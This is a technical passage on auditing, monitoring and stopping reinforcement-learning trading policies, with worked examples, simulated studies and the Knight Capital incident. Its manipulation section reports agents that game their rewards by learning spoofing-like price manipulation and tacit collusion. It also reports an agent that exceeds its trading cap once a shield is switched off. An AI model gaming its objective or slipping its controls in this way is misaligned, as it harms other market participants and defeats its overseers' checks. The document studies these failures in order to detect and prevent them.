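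The sum in the last column is an instance of the *performance difference lemma*, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) credits to Kakade and Langford (2002). With A as the advantage defined earlier, the lemma is

V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E[A_old(s₀, a₀) + γA_old(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_old(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here the new policy chooses the actions and so determines which states come next. The table sets γ to 1 for simplicity. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) shows that if the new policy's average advantage over the old one is at least zero in every state, the new policy can't do worse overall. The reverse isn't true, since the new rule in the table does better despite a negative advantage at the first step.

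The 99.3% covers only the states where a policy was wrongly inactive according to the reference, weighted by how often the old policy visited them. The replacement rules acted in every state and led to a different mix of states, so a negative result in the first test doesn't rule out a gain in the second.

Some explanation methods test only the first kind of change. At each point in a run, Clifford and colleagues replace the agent's chosen action with a different one, then let the old policy continue. In their two simulated control tasks, every such change made the run longer or reduced its reward. They take this as evidence that the agent followed the best path. But they had first picked out an especially good run. The test also can't reveal a better policy that requires several coordinated changes, so the old policy in the table would pass it.

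Zeng and colleagues tested their audit by planting three errors. They hid information from the reference's rule, forced a policy not to trade, and followed a correct first action with the worst possible later decisions. The audit identified each error correctly, but it requires the equations that generate prices, which no trading desk knows. It also doesn't show which part of the training made the policies inactive.

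### The Bitcoin replay

Zeng and colleagues applied only the idea behind the fourth stage to real data. They trained 50 policies on minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2021 to 2023 and froze them. They then wrote a rule by hand that overrides a policy when its probability of keeping its position is above 90% and either buying or selling strongly dominates recent trades. The rule takes a position in the dominant direction, holds it for a fixed time, and returns control to the policy.

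They tried nine versions of the rule on 2024 data, using 40 of the policies. The best one acted when the imbalance was in the top quarter of its training values and held for 60 minutes. They then tested this version, unchanged, on all 50 policies over 2025. It improved the average daily result by 135.03 basis points, and 46 of the 50 policies did better. Choosing the rule on one year and testing it on the next makes it less likely that the gain is an accident of selection.

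The gain came from lower trading costs, which fell by 138.74 basis points a day, while profit before costs fell by 3.71. At 1.5 basis points per unit traded, the cost reduction amounts to about 92 fewer units a day. The rule was meant to correct inaction, but it helped mostly by making the policies trade less, probably because each override fixed the position for an hour. One could test whether the buying and selling imbalance matters by keeping the 60-minute hold but choosing its direction at random.

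The gain is also measured against the original policies, which were paying very high costs. A policy that never trades earns zero, and Zeng and colleagues don't claim that the improved policies do better than that. They presented the replay as an illustration and did not run the full audit on it. The test used recorded prices, which don't respond to the policy's own orders.

### Estimating another policy's results from the log

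Without a perfect reference, a desk can use its log of real decisions for *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well one policy would have done from decisions made by another. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) describes three basic methods.

The first, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. For n decisions with reward r, the estimate is

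(1/n) · Σ (π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · r

Suppose an execution policy can buy at once or post a limit order and wait. In 100 similar states, it bought at once 80 times, at an average cost of 2 basis points, and posted 20 times, at an average cost of 1, including the cost of buying later if the limit order didn't fill. A new policy would buy at once only 40% of the time. Each immediate purchase therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each posted order gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimated cost is

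(80 · 0.5 · 2 + 20 · 3 · 1) / 100 = 1.4 basis points

The second method fits a model that predicts the reward of each action, then averages its predictions over the new policy's choices. Its estimates vary less than the first method's, but they are biased if the model is wrong. The third, the *doubly robust* method, starts with those predictions and uses importance weights to correct their errors. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the reward model or the old policy's probabilities are correct. A desk that logs the old policy's action probabilities already meets the second condition.

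### Missing alternatives

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the old policy rarely took the actions that the new one prefers. If the execution policy had posted only two of the 100 orders, each would receive a weight of 30 and the estimate would depend heavily on those two. A common measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each decision. It falls from 50 in the original example to about 5.5 here. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026), which studies advertising auctions, also uses this measure and warns that an attractive average may rest on a small part of the log.

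If the old policy had never posted an order, the formula would give a wrong estimate without any warning. Each immediate purchase would get a weight of 0.4, and the estimated cost would be 0.8 basis points, lower than the cost of either action, because the formula would count the 60% of decisions with no record as costing nothing. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the size of this bias equals the expected reward from the missing actions, so more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. They compare three remedies: forbidding actions that the log doesn't contain, predicting their rewards, and considering only new policies that rarely take them. The last worked particularly well in their tests.

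The problem is especially severe for a policy that always takes its highest-rated action, because the log contains no other actions for a given state. Tanaka and Muroi (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, found that standard methods were badly biased on logs from such policies. Their fix relies on random variation in what users click, so it doesn't apply directly to trading. A desk could instead let the policy choose at random between nearly tied actions on small orders, and log the probabilities. AHL's experiment did something similar with its two trading methods.

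Simple importance sampling also has difficulty with long sequences. To evaluate a whole day of the invented agent's decisions, it multiplies 390 ratios. If each ratio were only 1.1, their product would be about 10¹⁶. Uehara and colleagues explain that this exponential growth in error is avoidable if the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, because the estimate can then weight individual states instead of whole histories. A trading state that omits other traders' hidden orders may not meet this condition.

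The estimate also fails if something not recorded in the log influenced the action. For instance, if a trader paused the agent whenever alarming news arrived, the remaining decisions would over-represent calm days.

### Market impact

Unlike a doctor or an advertiser, a trading desk can usually calculate what a small position would have earned even if the policy never took it, because the desk can still see how the price moved. But this calculation assumes that the trade wouldn't have changed the price. The basic form of off-policy evaluation has a similar weakness. It assumes that each reward depends only on the action taken at that time, which is false if a purchase now makes the next one more expensive.

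Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, show how recorded data can hide this effect. They added large buy orders, each for twice the number of shares offered at the best price, to a replay of real order-book messages. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged. When they placed large orders in an artificial market with 100 simple traders who could react, the price settled at a new level. A policy that buys in many slices would therefore look cheaper in the replay than in the artificial market.

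It's uncertain which result is more realistic. Balch and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what a real market would have done without a particular order. Their artificial traders were also very simple.

Small orders reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes the assumption of no market reaction as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading volume, but harder to justify at 6.9%. *Interpretable ML for High-Frequency Execution* (2023) notes that even a new limit order at the best price changes the balance of buy and sell orders that other traders see.

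*Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (Linna, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the market would have reacted to an order that nobody sent by comparing a trained model's price forecasts with and without that order. For the scenarios with a clear effect, the predicted direction matched historical outcomes 97.2% of the time. The result covers only short-term effects, and the historical orders may have been sent for reasons that also moved the price. A desk can use such estimates to choose which alternatives to test in a small live trial.

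### A verdict on one flagged decision

The agent and all the figures in this investigation are invented. At 14:35 one Tuesday, the agent stayed flat although its buy signal was 0.8. The distilled copy would have gone long, so the monitor flagged the decision. The price rose 12 basis points over the next 15 minutes, and the trader wants a rule that forces the agent to buy whenever the signal is above 0.7.

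The exchange's record confirms the signal, the clock is correct and the broker's record shows a flat position. Replay returns the same probabilities as the log, with a 93% chance of staying flat. The state is familiar because every input is within its normal range and the desk finds 500 similar minutes in 250 recorded days. The desk chooses these minutes by their inputs alone, because choosing minutes that came before a price rise would make buying look better than it was.

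The signal is 0.8 at 14:35, as it was when the agent bought at 10:42, but volatility has fallen from 1.2% to 0.5%. When the desk raises volatility to 1.2% in the replay, the agent buys. It has apparently learned that the same signal predicts a smaller price move when volatility is low, which is a plausible reason not to pay for a trade.

The 12-point rise doesn't settle the matter. If 15-minute price moves in these conditions have a standard deviation of 10 basis points, a rise at least that large happens about 12% of the time even when the signal predicts nothing. The desk therefore runs two alternatives from each of the 500 similar minutes. It uses the same recorded random draws in every run, so that chance doesn't create differences between them. The figures are averages in basis points, relative to staying flat:

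| Alternative | Holding time | Price gain | Trading cost | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy once, then let the old policy resume | 3 minutes | 1.8 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Buy, and hold until the signal turns negative | 15 minutes | 5.2 | 3.0 | +2.2 |

The developer chose the second rule on earlier data, so these 500 cases are a fair test of it. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the rule's average result is about 0.45 basis points. Market impact of 0.5 basis points on each trade would reduce the gain from 2.2 to 1.2 basis points, which is still clearly positive. An impact of 1.1 basis points would eliminate it.

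Staying flat at 14:35 was therefore the right action for this policy, and the desk rejects the trader's rule, which would lose about 1.2 basis points per purchase. But the policy probably sells too soon in quiet markets. The desk closes the alert without overriding the agent and asks the developer to test the longer holding rule on small live orders, choosing at random which rule handles each order.

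## Detecting manipulation and collusion the policy has learned

The test in the last example was how much money each trading rule made, and a policy that profits by misleading other traders would pass it. Such a policy may also never trigger an alert, because if it learned to mislead before launch, its live behaviour will match its test record.

### When a policy satisfies its reward but not its designers

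*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that ignored the finish line and went in circles to collect bonus points. Its market example is *spoofing*, placing orders to create a false impression of supply or demand. A policy with shares to sell may get better prices in training after posting buy orders. The reward includes the better prices but not the harm to traders misled by those orders.

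Most of the monitors described so far would miss this habit, because the policy's reference record contains the same buy orders. To find it, a desk needs a standard that doesn't come from the policy, such as a written rule about cancelled orders.

The training environment limits what a policy can learn. A policy gains nothing by misleading other traders in a replay of historical prices. It can learn to profit from its own effect on prices only in a simulator that models this effect, or in the live market. More realistic simulators, which firms have good reasons to want, therefore also give a policy more opportunity to learn manipulation.

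The AFM warns that adding integrity constraints to the objective may not remove the harmful behaviour, and that later training can weaken the constraints. It wants firms to be able to show that the constraints still work after deployment and retraining, and it wants supervisors to monitor how the models behave in live trading. The analysis is exploratory and draws on academic research and examples from other fields, not on live trading policies that learned to manipulate.

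### A simulated test of learned price manipulation

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could find manipulation without any knowledge of how the market works. They defined price manipulation narrowly as a series of trades that starts and ends with no position but has a positive expected profit because of how the trades move the price.

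In their simulated market, each trade has a temporary effect, which worsens its own price in proportion to its size, and a permanent effect on later prices of

θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ

where v is the number of shares bought (negative for a sale) and θ sets the strength of the effect. The exponent δ is below 1, so doubling a trade less than doubles its permanent effect. This curvature is what makes manipulation possible in the model. Tsaknaki and colleagues set δ to 0.1, an extreme value at which a trade a thousand times larger moves the price only about twice as far.

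The agent has to start and end each 21-step period with no shares, so it can't profit just by holding shares while the market rises. Two methods then compete:

- The *model-based method* starts with the correct formulas but not their parameters. It estimates these from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each executed at a constant pace, and then calculates the best series of trades.
- The *reinforcement learning agent* has no formulas. It trains a neural network on 500 simulated periods and receives only its position, the time and the price.

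Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the results on 1,000 new periods at each of three levels of volatility. The table gives the average profit per period in units of 0.0001:

| Volatility | Reinforcement learning | Model-based, 500 orders | Model-based, 5,000 orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (0.0168) | 11 (p = 0.40) | −5,942 | −4,082 |
| Medium (0.0030) | 5 (p = 0.01) | −2,562 | 1 |
| Low (0.0020) | 5 (p = 0.001) | −1,071 | 13 |

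With equal amounts of data, the learning agent did better at every volatility level. With ten times as much data, the model-based method did better at low volatility. (One sentence in the paper attributes this result to the 500-order version, but that version lost money in the paper's results.) At medium volatility, the paper counts the 5,000-order version as significantly profitable, although only 5% of its repetitions passed a test at the 5% level, about as many as would pass by chance.

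Tsaknaki and colleagues based the high volatility level on real data from Microsoft shares in April 2018. At that level, no method made a statistically significant profit, even with full knowledge of the market. The agent succeeded when volatility was less than a fifth as high.

It's also unclear what the agent learned. The paper's reward formula adds the value of shares the agent buys, although a purchase should reduce its cash. With this reward, the agent bought first and sold at the end. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, it sold first. The agent may therefore have been responding to how the reward scored each step rather than to anything it had learned about its effect on prices. The comparison also appears to use a single trained agent against 100 repetitions of the model-based method.

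The experiment is still a useful warning, because the agent developed a manipulative strategy that nobody had programmed. Agents in earlier simulations had more help. As Tsaknaki and colleagues describe it, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues (2016) gave an agent ready-made honest and manipulative actions, including spoofing, and it learned only when each was worthwhile under different trading costs, penalties and levels of liquidity. In Mizuta (2020), a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by repeated variation and selection, produced a strategy that pushed up the price and sold to simulated trend-following traders.

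### How learning traders can collude without an agreement

Some harmful behaviour involves several firms' policies. Suppose two traders both know that a stock is worth €1.20 more than its price, and each 1,000 shares that either of them buys raises the price both pay by €0.10:

| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price rises by | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
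| 4,000 | 4,000 | €0.80 | €1,600 | €1,600 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | €0.60 | €1,800 | €1,800 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | €0.75 | €2,025 | €1,350 |

The first row is the *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither trader can earn more by changing only their own order. A cartel would choose the second row, in which both traders earn more at the expense of the people who sell to them, and the price reflects less of what the traders know. But each trader is tempted to buy 4,500 shares, as in the third row, so a cartel normally needs some way to discourage this. *Tacit collusion* is an outcome like the second row that arises without any agreement.

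In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied whether learning traders reach collusive outcomes. In each period of their simulated market, a few informed traders receive a signal about the value of a new asset. They trade alongside noise traders, who trade at random, and investors who ignore news and buy when the price is low relative to the asset's expected long-term value. A market maker sets the price to limit both its pricing errors and its inventory costs.

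Each informed trader is a separate *Q-learning* program. It keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state, and updates one entry after each trade. It mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often over time. The state consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. The programs can't communicate, and each one learns only from its own profits.

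Across a wide range of settings, the programs traded less aggressively on their information than in the Nash equilibrium and earned more. Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms for this.

In the first, the programs learn *price-trigger strategies*. Each program holds back as long as the last price move was moderate. If somebody trades aggressively, the price moves further, and all the programs then trade aggressively for a while, which removes the extra profit. The programs start out trading aggressively against each other, and they lower their estimates of the value of aggressive trades as those trades earn less. By occasionally trying random actions, they then find that holding back earns more after a moderate price move. When all of them hold back, the next price move is moderate too, so they keep holding back. This works only if prices carry enough information about the traders' orders,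 which requires little noise trading and many investors who ignore news.

The second mechanism, *over-pruning*, occurs when prices are too noisy for the first to work. A program may place a large order just as noise traders happen to trade the same way. The price moves against it, the trade does badly and the program lowers its estimate of the value of large orders. It then stops placing them, so it gets no new results to correct an estimate lowered by bad luck. The program does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps choosing those actions and gets ordinary results. Over time, the programs abandon aggressive trades that would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

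### Whether this happens in real markets

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about language and perhaps about law, since they also write that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. But it doesn't affect their finding that the simulated traders earned more than they would have in competition.

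A bigger uncertainty is whether real policies learn under similar conditions. The simulated programs learn by trading against one another until they have almost stopped trying random actions. Policies that keep learning in the live market are closer to this, but a policy that a firm trains in its own simulator and then freezes cannot adapt to real rivals. The surveys described earlier suggest that few firms use reinforcement learning to trade.

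Over-pruning may carry over more easily because it doesn't require the policies to respond to each other. Firms that train with similar methods on similar data could produce policies that are all too cautious. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that a market may work well even when its traders are individually naive, but that this argument assumes their mistakes are independent.

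Measuring collusion is also harder in a real market. A natural index is

(profit − Nash profit) / (cartel profit − Nash profit)

which is 0 in the Nash equilibrium and 1 in a perfect cartel. Suppose the two traders in the example always buy 4,000 shares each. If 1,000 shares raise the price by €0.10, the index is 0. If the market becomes deeper and the effect falls to €0.08, the index jumps to 0.96, even though neither trader has changed anything. In a thinner market with an effect of €0.12, it falls to −2.2.

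### What a firm can monitor

The timing of cancellations is more useful for detecting spoofing than their overall rate. A high rate is weak evidence because honest market makers cancel most of their orders as prices move. A market maker that has just bought shares has more reason to sell, so it should normally keep its sell orders or lower their price. If the policy cancels 90% of its sell orders within two seconds of a purchase, without replacing them, and only 15% in other two-second periods, the desk should find out why. A hand-written market-making rule run on the same data is a better baseline than the policy's own past behavior.

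The desk can also compare the policy's orders on the two sides of the order book. If the policy has 6,000 shares to buy, the desk can check how many sell orders it posts, how large they are and how many fill. Large sell orders that almost never fill are suspicious, but if the orders are small and often fill, the policy may just be earning the gap between buying and selling prices.

A third check estimates how much of the policy's profit comes from its own effect on prices. Suppose a policy buys 1,000 shares at €50.03 and sells them at €50.13, for a profit of €100. A model of price impact estimates that without the policy's orders, including those it cancelled, the prices would have been €50.00 and €50.05. The policy would then have made €50, so the other €50 came from its own effect on prices. The profit from this effect is normally negative, because a trader's orders tend to raise the price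 it buys at and lower the price it sells at. If it is positive on average, the policy may be manipulating the price.

The estimate depends on the impact model, so the desk should also make a simpler check by comparing live results with replays on recorded prices. Replays leave out the policy's impact, so live results are usually worse. If live results are consistently better than replays of similar days, the desk should find out why.

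Both checks need many trades. At medium volatility, the agent trained by Tsaknaki and colleagues averaged a profit of only 0.065 standard deviations per round trip. With the 5% false-positive rate and 80% power used earlier, a desk would need about 1,500 round trips to detect that profit.

To check for collusion, the desk can test how the policy responds when a rival changes its behavior. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* does this for programs that set product prices, by making a rival cut its price and then raise it. The learned program cut its own price after a cut and generally raised it after a rise. The paper treats this pattern as necessary for calling a policy collusive.

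A trading desk could run its stored policy in a simulator and make one rival trade aggressively for a single period. In the earlier example, a price-trigger policy would switch from 3,000 shares to about 4,000 for some time, then return. A policy that responds only to its own forecast would continue as before. The test isn't conclusive, because a policy that follows price trends might react similarly to the larger price move. It also can't detect over-pruning, in which the policy trades too cautiously whatever its rivals do.

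### What one firm's records leave out

Even a complete log isn't enough to establish collusion. If the policy buys 3,000 shares when a competitive policy would buy 4,000, it may be colluding, but it may also have a high risk penalty, have a strict order limit or overestimate its own price impact. To tell these explanations apart, the firm would need to know how its rivals trade and how they would respond to a change. Its market data usually doesn't identify who sent the other orders, and it can't safely ask its rivals about their trading policies because antitrust authorities look for that kind of communication.

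Exchanges and supervisors have some of the missing evidence:

| Evidence | The firm | An exchange | A supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy's inputs, probabilities and proposed actions | Yes | No | If it asks the firm |
| The firm's orders on all venues | Yes | Only on its own venue | By combining records |
| Which firms sent the other orders | Usually not | On its own venue | By combining records |
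| How rivals' policies respond in a simulator | No | No | If it obtains and tests them |

An exchange could notice that three firms always widen their quotes within a second of each other, but they may all be responding to the same news. A supervisor could go further by asking all three for their logs and testing their policies together. The AFM notes that the risks may extend across firms, venues and jurisdictions, and it wants to discuss with other European regulators whether existing market monitoring is enough.

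### What attributions add

An attribution doesn't show the purpose of an order. A price-trigger policy and an ordinary trend-following policy both rely on the last price. Attributions for an honest market maker and a spoofer may both give most of the credit to the balance of orders in the book. An attribution may not reveal over-pruning at all, because the problem is an order that the policy never places.

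Attributions are more useful when they reveal a dependence with no ordinary explanation. Suppose the policy with 6,000 shares to buy posts a large sell order, and SHAP attributes most of that decision to the number of shares left to buy. Having more to buy is not normally a reason to sell. The desk still has to test whether the order is manipulative, which it can do by running the policy in a simulator twice, once with traders who react to orders in the book and once with traders who ignore them. If the policy buys more cheaply only when others react, and its sell orders rarely fill, it is profiting from the impression those orders create.

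This establishes an effect but not intent, which the AFM describes as complicated to determine after the fact. A desk doesn't have to determine intent before it stops the behaviour.

### Building compliance rules into an execution agent

A firm can prevent some misconduct instead of looking for it afterwards. *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) proposes an agent that sells a large order on two exchanges under three rules. It may account for at most 10% of the volume on each exchange in any minute. It may not sell too far below the market price, for example more than 0.5% below. And it may not trade with itself, as would happen if it offered shares at $100 on one exchange and bid $101 for them on the other.

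The agent was trained with PPO and penalised for proposing forbidden actions. A *shield*, similar to Tail-Safe's limit layer, replaces any forbidden action it still proposes with a nearby permitted one. At the end of the trading day, a *zero-knowledge proof* is meant to let an outsider verify that the agent followed the rules without seeing its trades.

Borjigin and He tested the agent on 100 simulated days, with 100,000 shares to sell on each. Cost is the shortfall against the price at the start, in basis points:

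| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation | Largest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Agent without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| In proportion to expected volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Even pace | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |

The shield cost about 0.1 basis points on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tightening the cap from 10% to 5% raised the agent's cost to about 3.5 basis points.

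Some of the paper's statistics are inconsistent. It gives a 95% margin of error of 0.10 for the shielded agent's average cost, but a standard deviation of 1.8 over 100 days implies a margin of about 0.35. It also reports no violations for a strategy that sold everything at once and took about 100% of the volume, ten times the cap. The abstract claims a lower variance than the benchmarks, but both simple schedules had a lower variance than the agent.

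The compliance claims also rest on generous assumptions. The agent could only sell, so it could not trade with itself. The shield caps the agent's trading at 10% of each minute's estimated volume, so the agent can exceed 10% of the actual volume if the estimate is too high. Borjigin and He checked the logs and simulated the audit but generated no cryptographic proofs.

More importantly, the three rules don't cover spoofing. A policy could post small orders near the market price, cancel them before they fill and never trade with itself, and it would pass the audit because it had followed every rule. A desk could add a limit on cancellations, but it would still need the checks on timing and profit to find misleading behaviour within the limit.

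In another test, Borjigin and He switched the shield off partway through the day. In one run the agent soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, twice the cap, even though training had penalised it for proposing such trades. A firm that relies on a shield therefore needs an alarm that goes off when the shield stops working.

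## Stopping, restarting and retraining the policy

A desk often has to respond to an alarm before it knows the cause, and it has options besides leaving the policy on or switching it off. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes responses that firms should define in advance, ranging from stopping an algorithm in one instrument to withdrawing from the market.

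### Matching the response to the evidence

The invented agent's desk could use these five responses, from the mildest to the most drastic. The evidence and the people are suggestions:

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Who may order it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watch more closely | One statistical alarm, such as a rise in the hold rate, while inputs and replay look normal | Trader or developer |
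| Cut the position limit from 1,000 shares to 200 | A confirmed change in behaviour that nobody can explain yet, or many unfamiliar states | Trader or market risk |
| Switch to a simple fallback rule | Sound data, but a policy that breaks its specification | Trader, if market risk agrees |
| Allow no new positions | Doubtful inputs, or a position that doesn't match the broker's record | Trader or market risk, acting alone |
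| Use the kill function and block new orders | A stream of orders that nobody can explain, or a limit that has failed | Trader or market risk, acting alone, or an automatic trigger |

The desk doesn't have to try the milder responses first. A fallback rule is useful when the job can't wait. For example, an execution desk can switch to buying at an even pace, and a hedging desk can switch to the delta hedge. The invented agent has no customer waiting, so it can go flat as its fallback. But a fallback rule that uses the policy's faulty inputs will fail too. If the clock is wrong, an even schedule will also trade at the wrong pace, so the desk should stop opening positions until it has fixed the clock.

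"No new positions" needs an exact definition. If the agent is long 1,000 shares, it may sell 1,000 to go flat, but not 2,000 to go short. The check has to use the broker's record, because the agent's own state may be wrong if confirmations were lost.

More than one person should be able to stop the policy, since a trader who expects it to make money may hesitate. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor the algorithm. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of its traders. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

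### What the kill function leaves behind

The kill function in RTS 6 cancels any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders or any subset of them, though the function doesn't have to be a single button.

After the desk cancels its orders, the invented agent could place a new one a minute later, so the desk also has to block new orders. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry body FIA, describes a kill switch that typically does both but may still allow orders that reduce risk. The FIA considers the switch a last resort that may be redundant if earlier controls work well.

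Neither version closes existing positions. If the agent has already bought 1,000 shares, cancelling its orders doesn't sell them. Cancelling can even increase the risk, because a market maker that has just bought shares may be relying on sell orders already in the book to sell them again. The FIA makes a similar point about exchanges that cancel a firm's orders when its connection fails, and wants firms to be able to decline this service.

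The desk therefore has to decide how to unwind the position. Suppose a fault has left the agent with 60,000 shares worth €3 million, and the stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%. The trading costs below are invented:

| Method | Expected trading cost | Standard deviation from price moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell everything at once | €15,000 | Close to zero |
| Sell evenly over two hours | €3,000 | €19,000 |
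| Sell evenly over two hours, with an index hedge | €3,600 | €15,000 |

If the position is sold evenly over a fraction T of a trading day, the standard deviation of the proceeds is about 2% · √(T/3) of the position's starting value. Selling slowly saves €12,000 on average, but if price moves are normally distributed around zero, it costs more than an immediate sale about 27% of the time. The index hedge removes only 20% of the standard deviation because the assumed correlation between the stock and the index is 0.6.

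When a desk stops a policy, it should sometimes keep the policy's position. If the policy was hedging an option, for example, selling its shares would expose the firm to the option's risk. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and to plan other ways of managing orders and positions after a shutdown.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. The software was hand-written, so the case is evidence about detecting and responding to failures, not about what policies learn. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

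The faulty program was a router that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and didn't retest the function. In 2012 its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, but reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

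| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages. A technician misses one of eight servers, and nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails before the market opens, reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Senior staff see large positions building up in an account. |
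| The next 45 minutes or so | The eighth server keeps sending slices of orders that are already full. Engineers look for the fault while the router stays connected. |
| During the search | Engineers remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which makes those servers run Power Peg as well. |

The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders. When it stopped, Knight was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

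Knight had information that could have exposed the fault earlier. It hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main risk screen showed positions without their limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Another part of the order system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but didn't send this information to the router. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

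The attempted repair made things worse because the engineers changed the software before they understood the fault, and while it was still trading. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A desk with a learned policy could make a similar mistake by restoring the policy's previous version. If the input software now sends the remaining time in seconds and the old version expects minutes, restoring it creates a new fault. The desk should stop the orders first, then test the old version by replay with the current software before it trades again.

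Knight also had to sell the shares. According to a blog post by Henrico Dolfing (2019), a large sale in the market would probably have pushed prices down, and Goldman Sachs bought the whole unwanted position at a price that cost Knight $440 million. Popper (2012), in the New York Times, reports the same loss, citing Knight's statement the next day. The SEC later put the loss at over $460 million.

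In an earlier incident, in October 2011, one of Knight's desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders too.

### When to stop before the cause is known

Stopping too readily also costs money. Let p be the probability that an alarm reflects a real fault, C the cost of a needless stop and L the extra loss from stopping late. Stopping now has the lower expected cost if

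p · L > (1 − p) · C

or p > C/(C + L).

Suppose the invented agent earns €1 a minute after costs, and each trade of 1,000 shares costs €7.50. A needless one-hour stop forfeits €60 of profit and adds €15 in costs to close and reopen a position, so C is €75. L depends on the fault. If the buy signal has stopped predicting prices, the agent earns nothing before costs and loses about €160 an hour in trading costs. If the agent has lost its confirmations and every limit has failed, it buys 1,000 shares a minute. After an hour it holds 60,000 shares, and selling them at once would cost €15,000.

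In the earlier example of a desk with 40 monitors, about 4% of alarms were real. With that probability, the expected costs are:

| | Useless signal | Runaway buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop now | 0.96 · €75 = €72 | 0.96 · €75 = €72 |
| Wait an hour | 0.04 · €160 = €6 | 0.04 · €15,000 = €600 |
| Stopping is cheaper if p exceeds | 32% | 0.5% |

The desk should keep trading while it investigates in the first case, but should not wait an hour in the second, even though the two alarms are equally likely to be false. It therefore needs a separate threshold for each type of alarm.

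A quick check can be better than either choice. After five minutes of runaway buying, the agent holds 5,000 shares. If the percentage cost of selling grows in proportion to the position, selling them costs about €104, and 4% of that is €4. The desk can therefore spend five minutes comparing the agent's position with the broker's record. But the loss grows with the square of the time, so an hour's delay costs 144 times as much as five minutes. The desk should set a deadline in advance and stop the agent if the check hasn't ruled out the fault by then.

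Smaller limits also help more against runaway buying, since halving the order size cuts that loss to a quarter but only halves the loss from a useless signal.

Popper puts Knight's loss at about $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute delay in stopping cost about $100 million on average. Even if we assume that a needless halt would have cost $5 million, stopping would have been worthwhile at any probability of a serious fault above about 5%. Knight's staff didn't know how much the firm would eventually lose, but they could see the positions growing.

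### Restarting after a stop

The PRA (2018) expects a person to restart trading after a kill switch has stopped it, and the written procedure to identify who has that authority. It also expects firms to test regularly whether the switch works and how fast. A sensible arrangement is to let either the trader or the market risk team stop the policy alone, but to require both to agree before it restarts.

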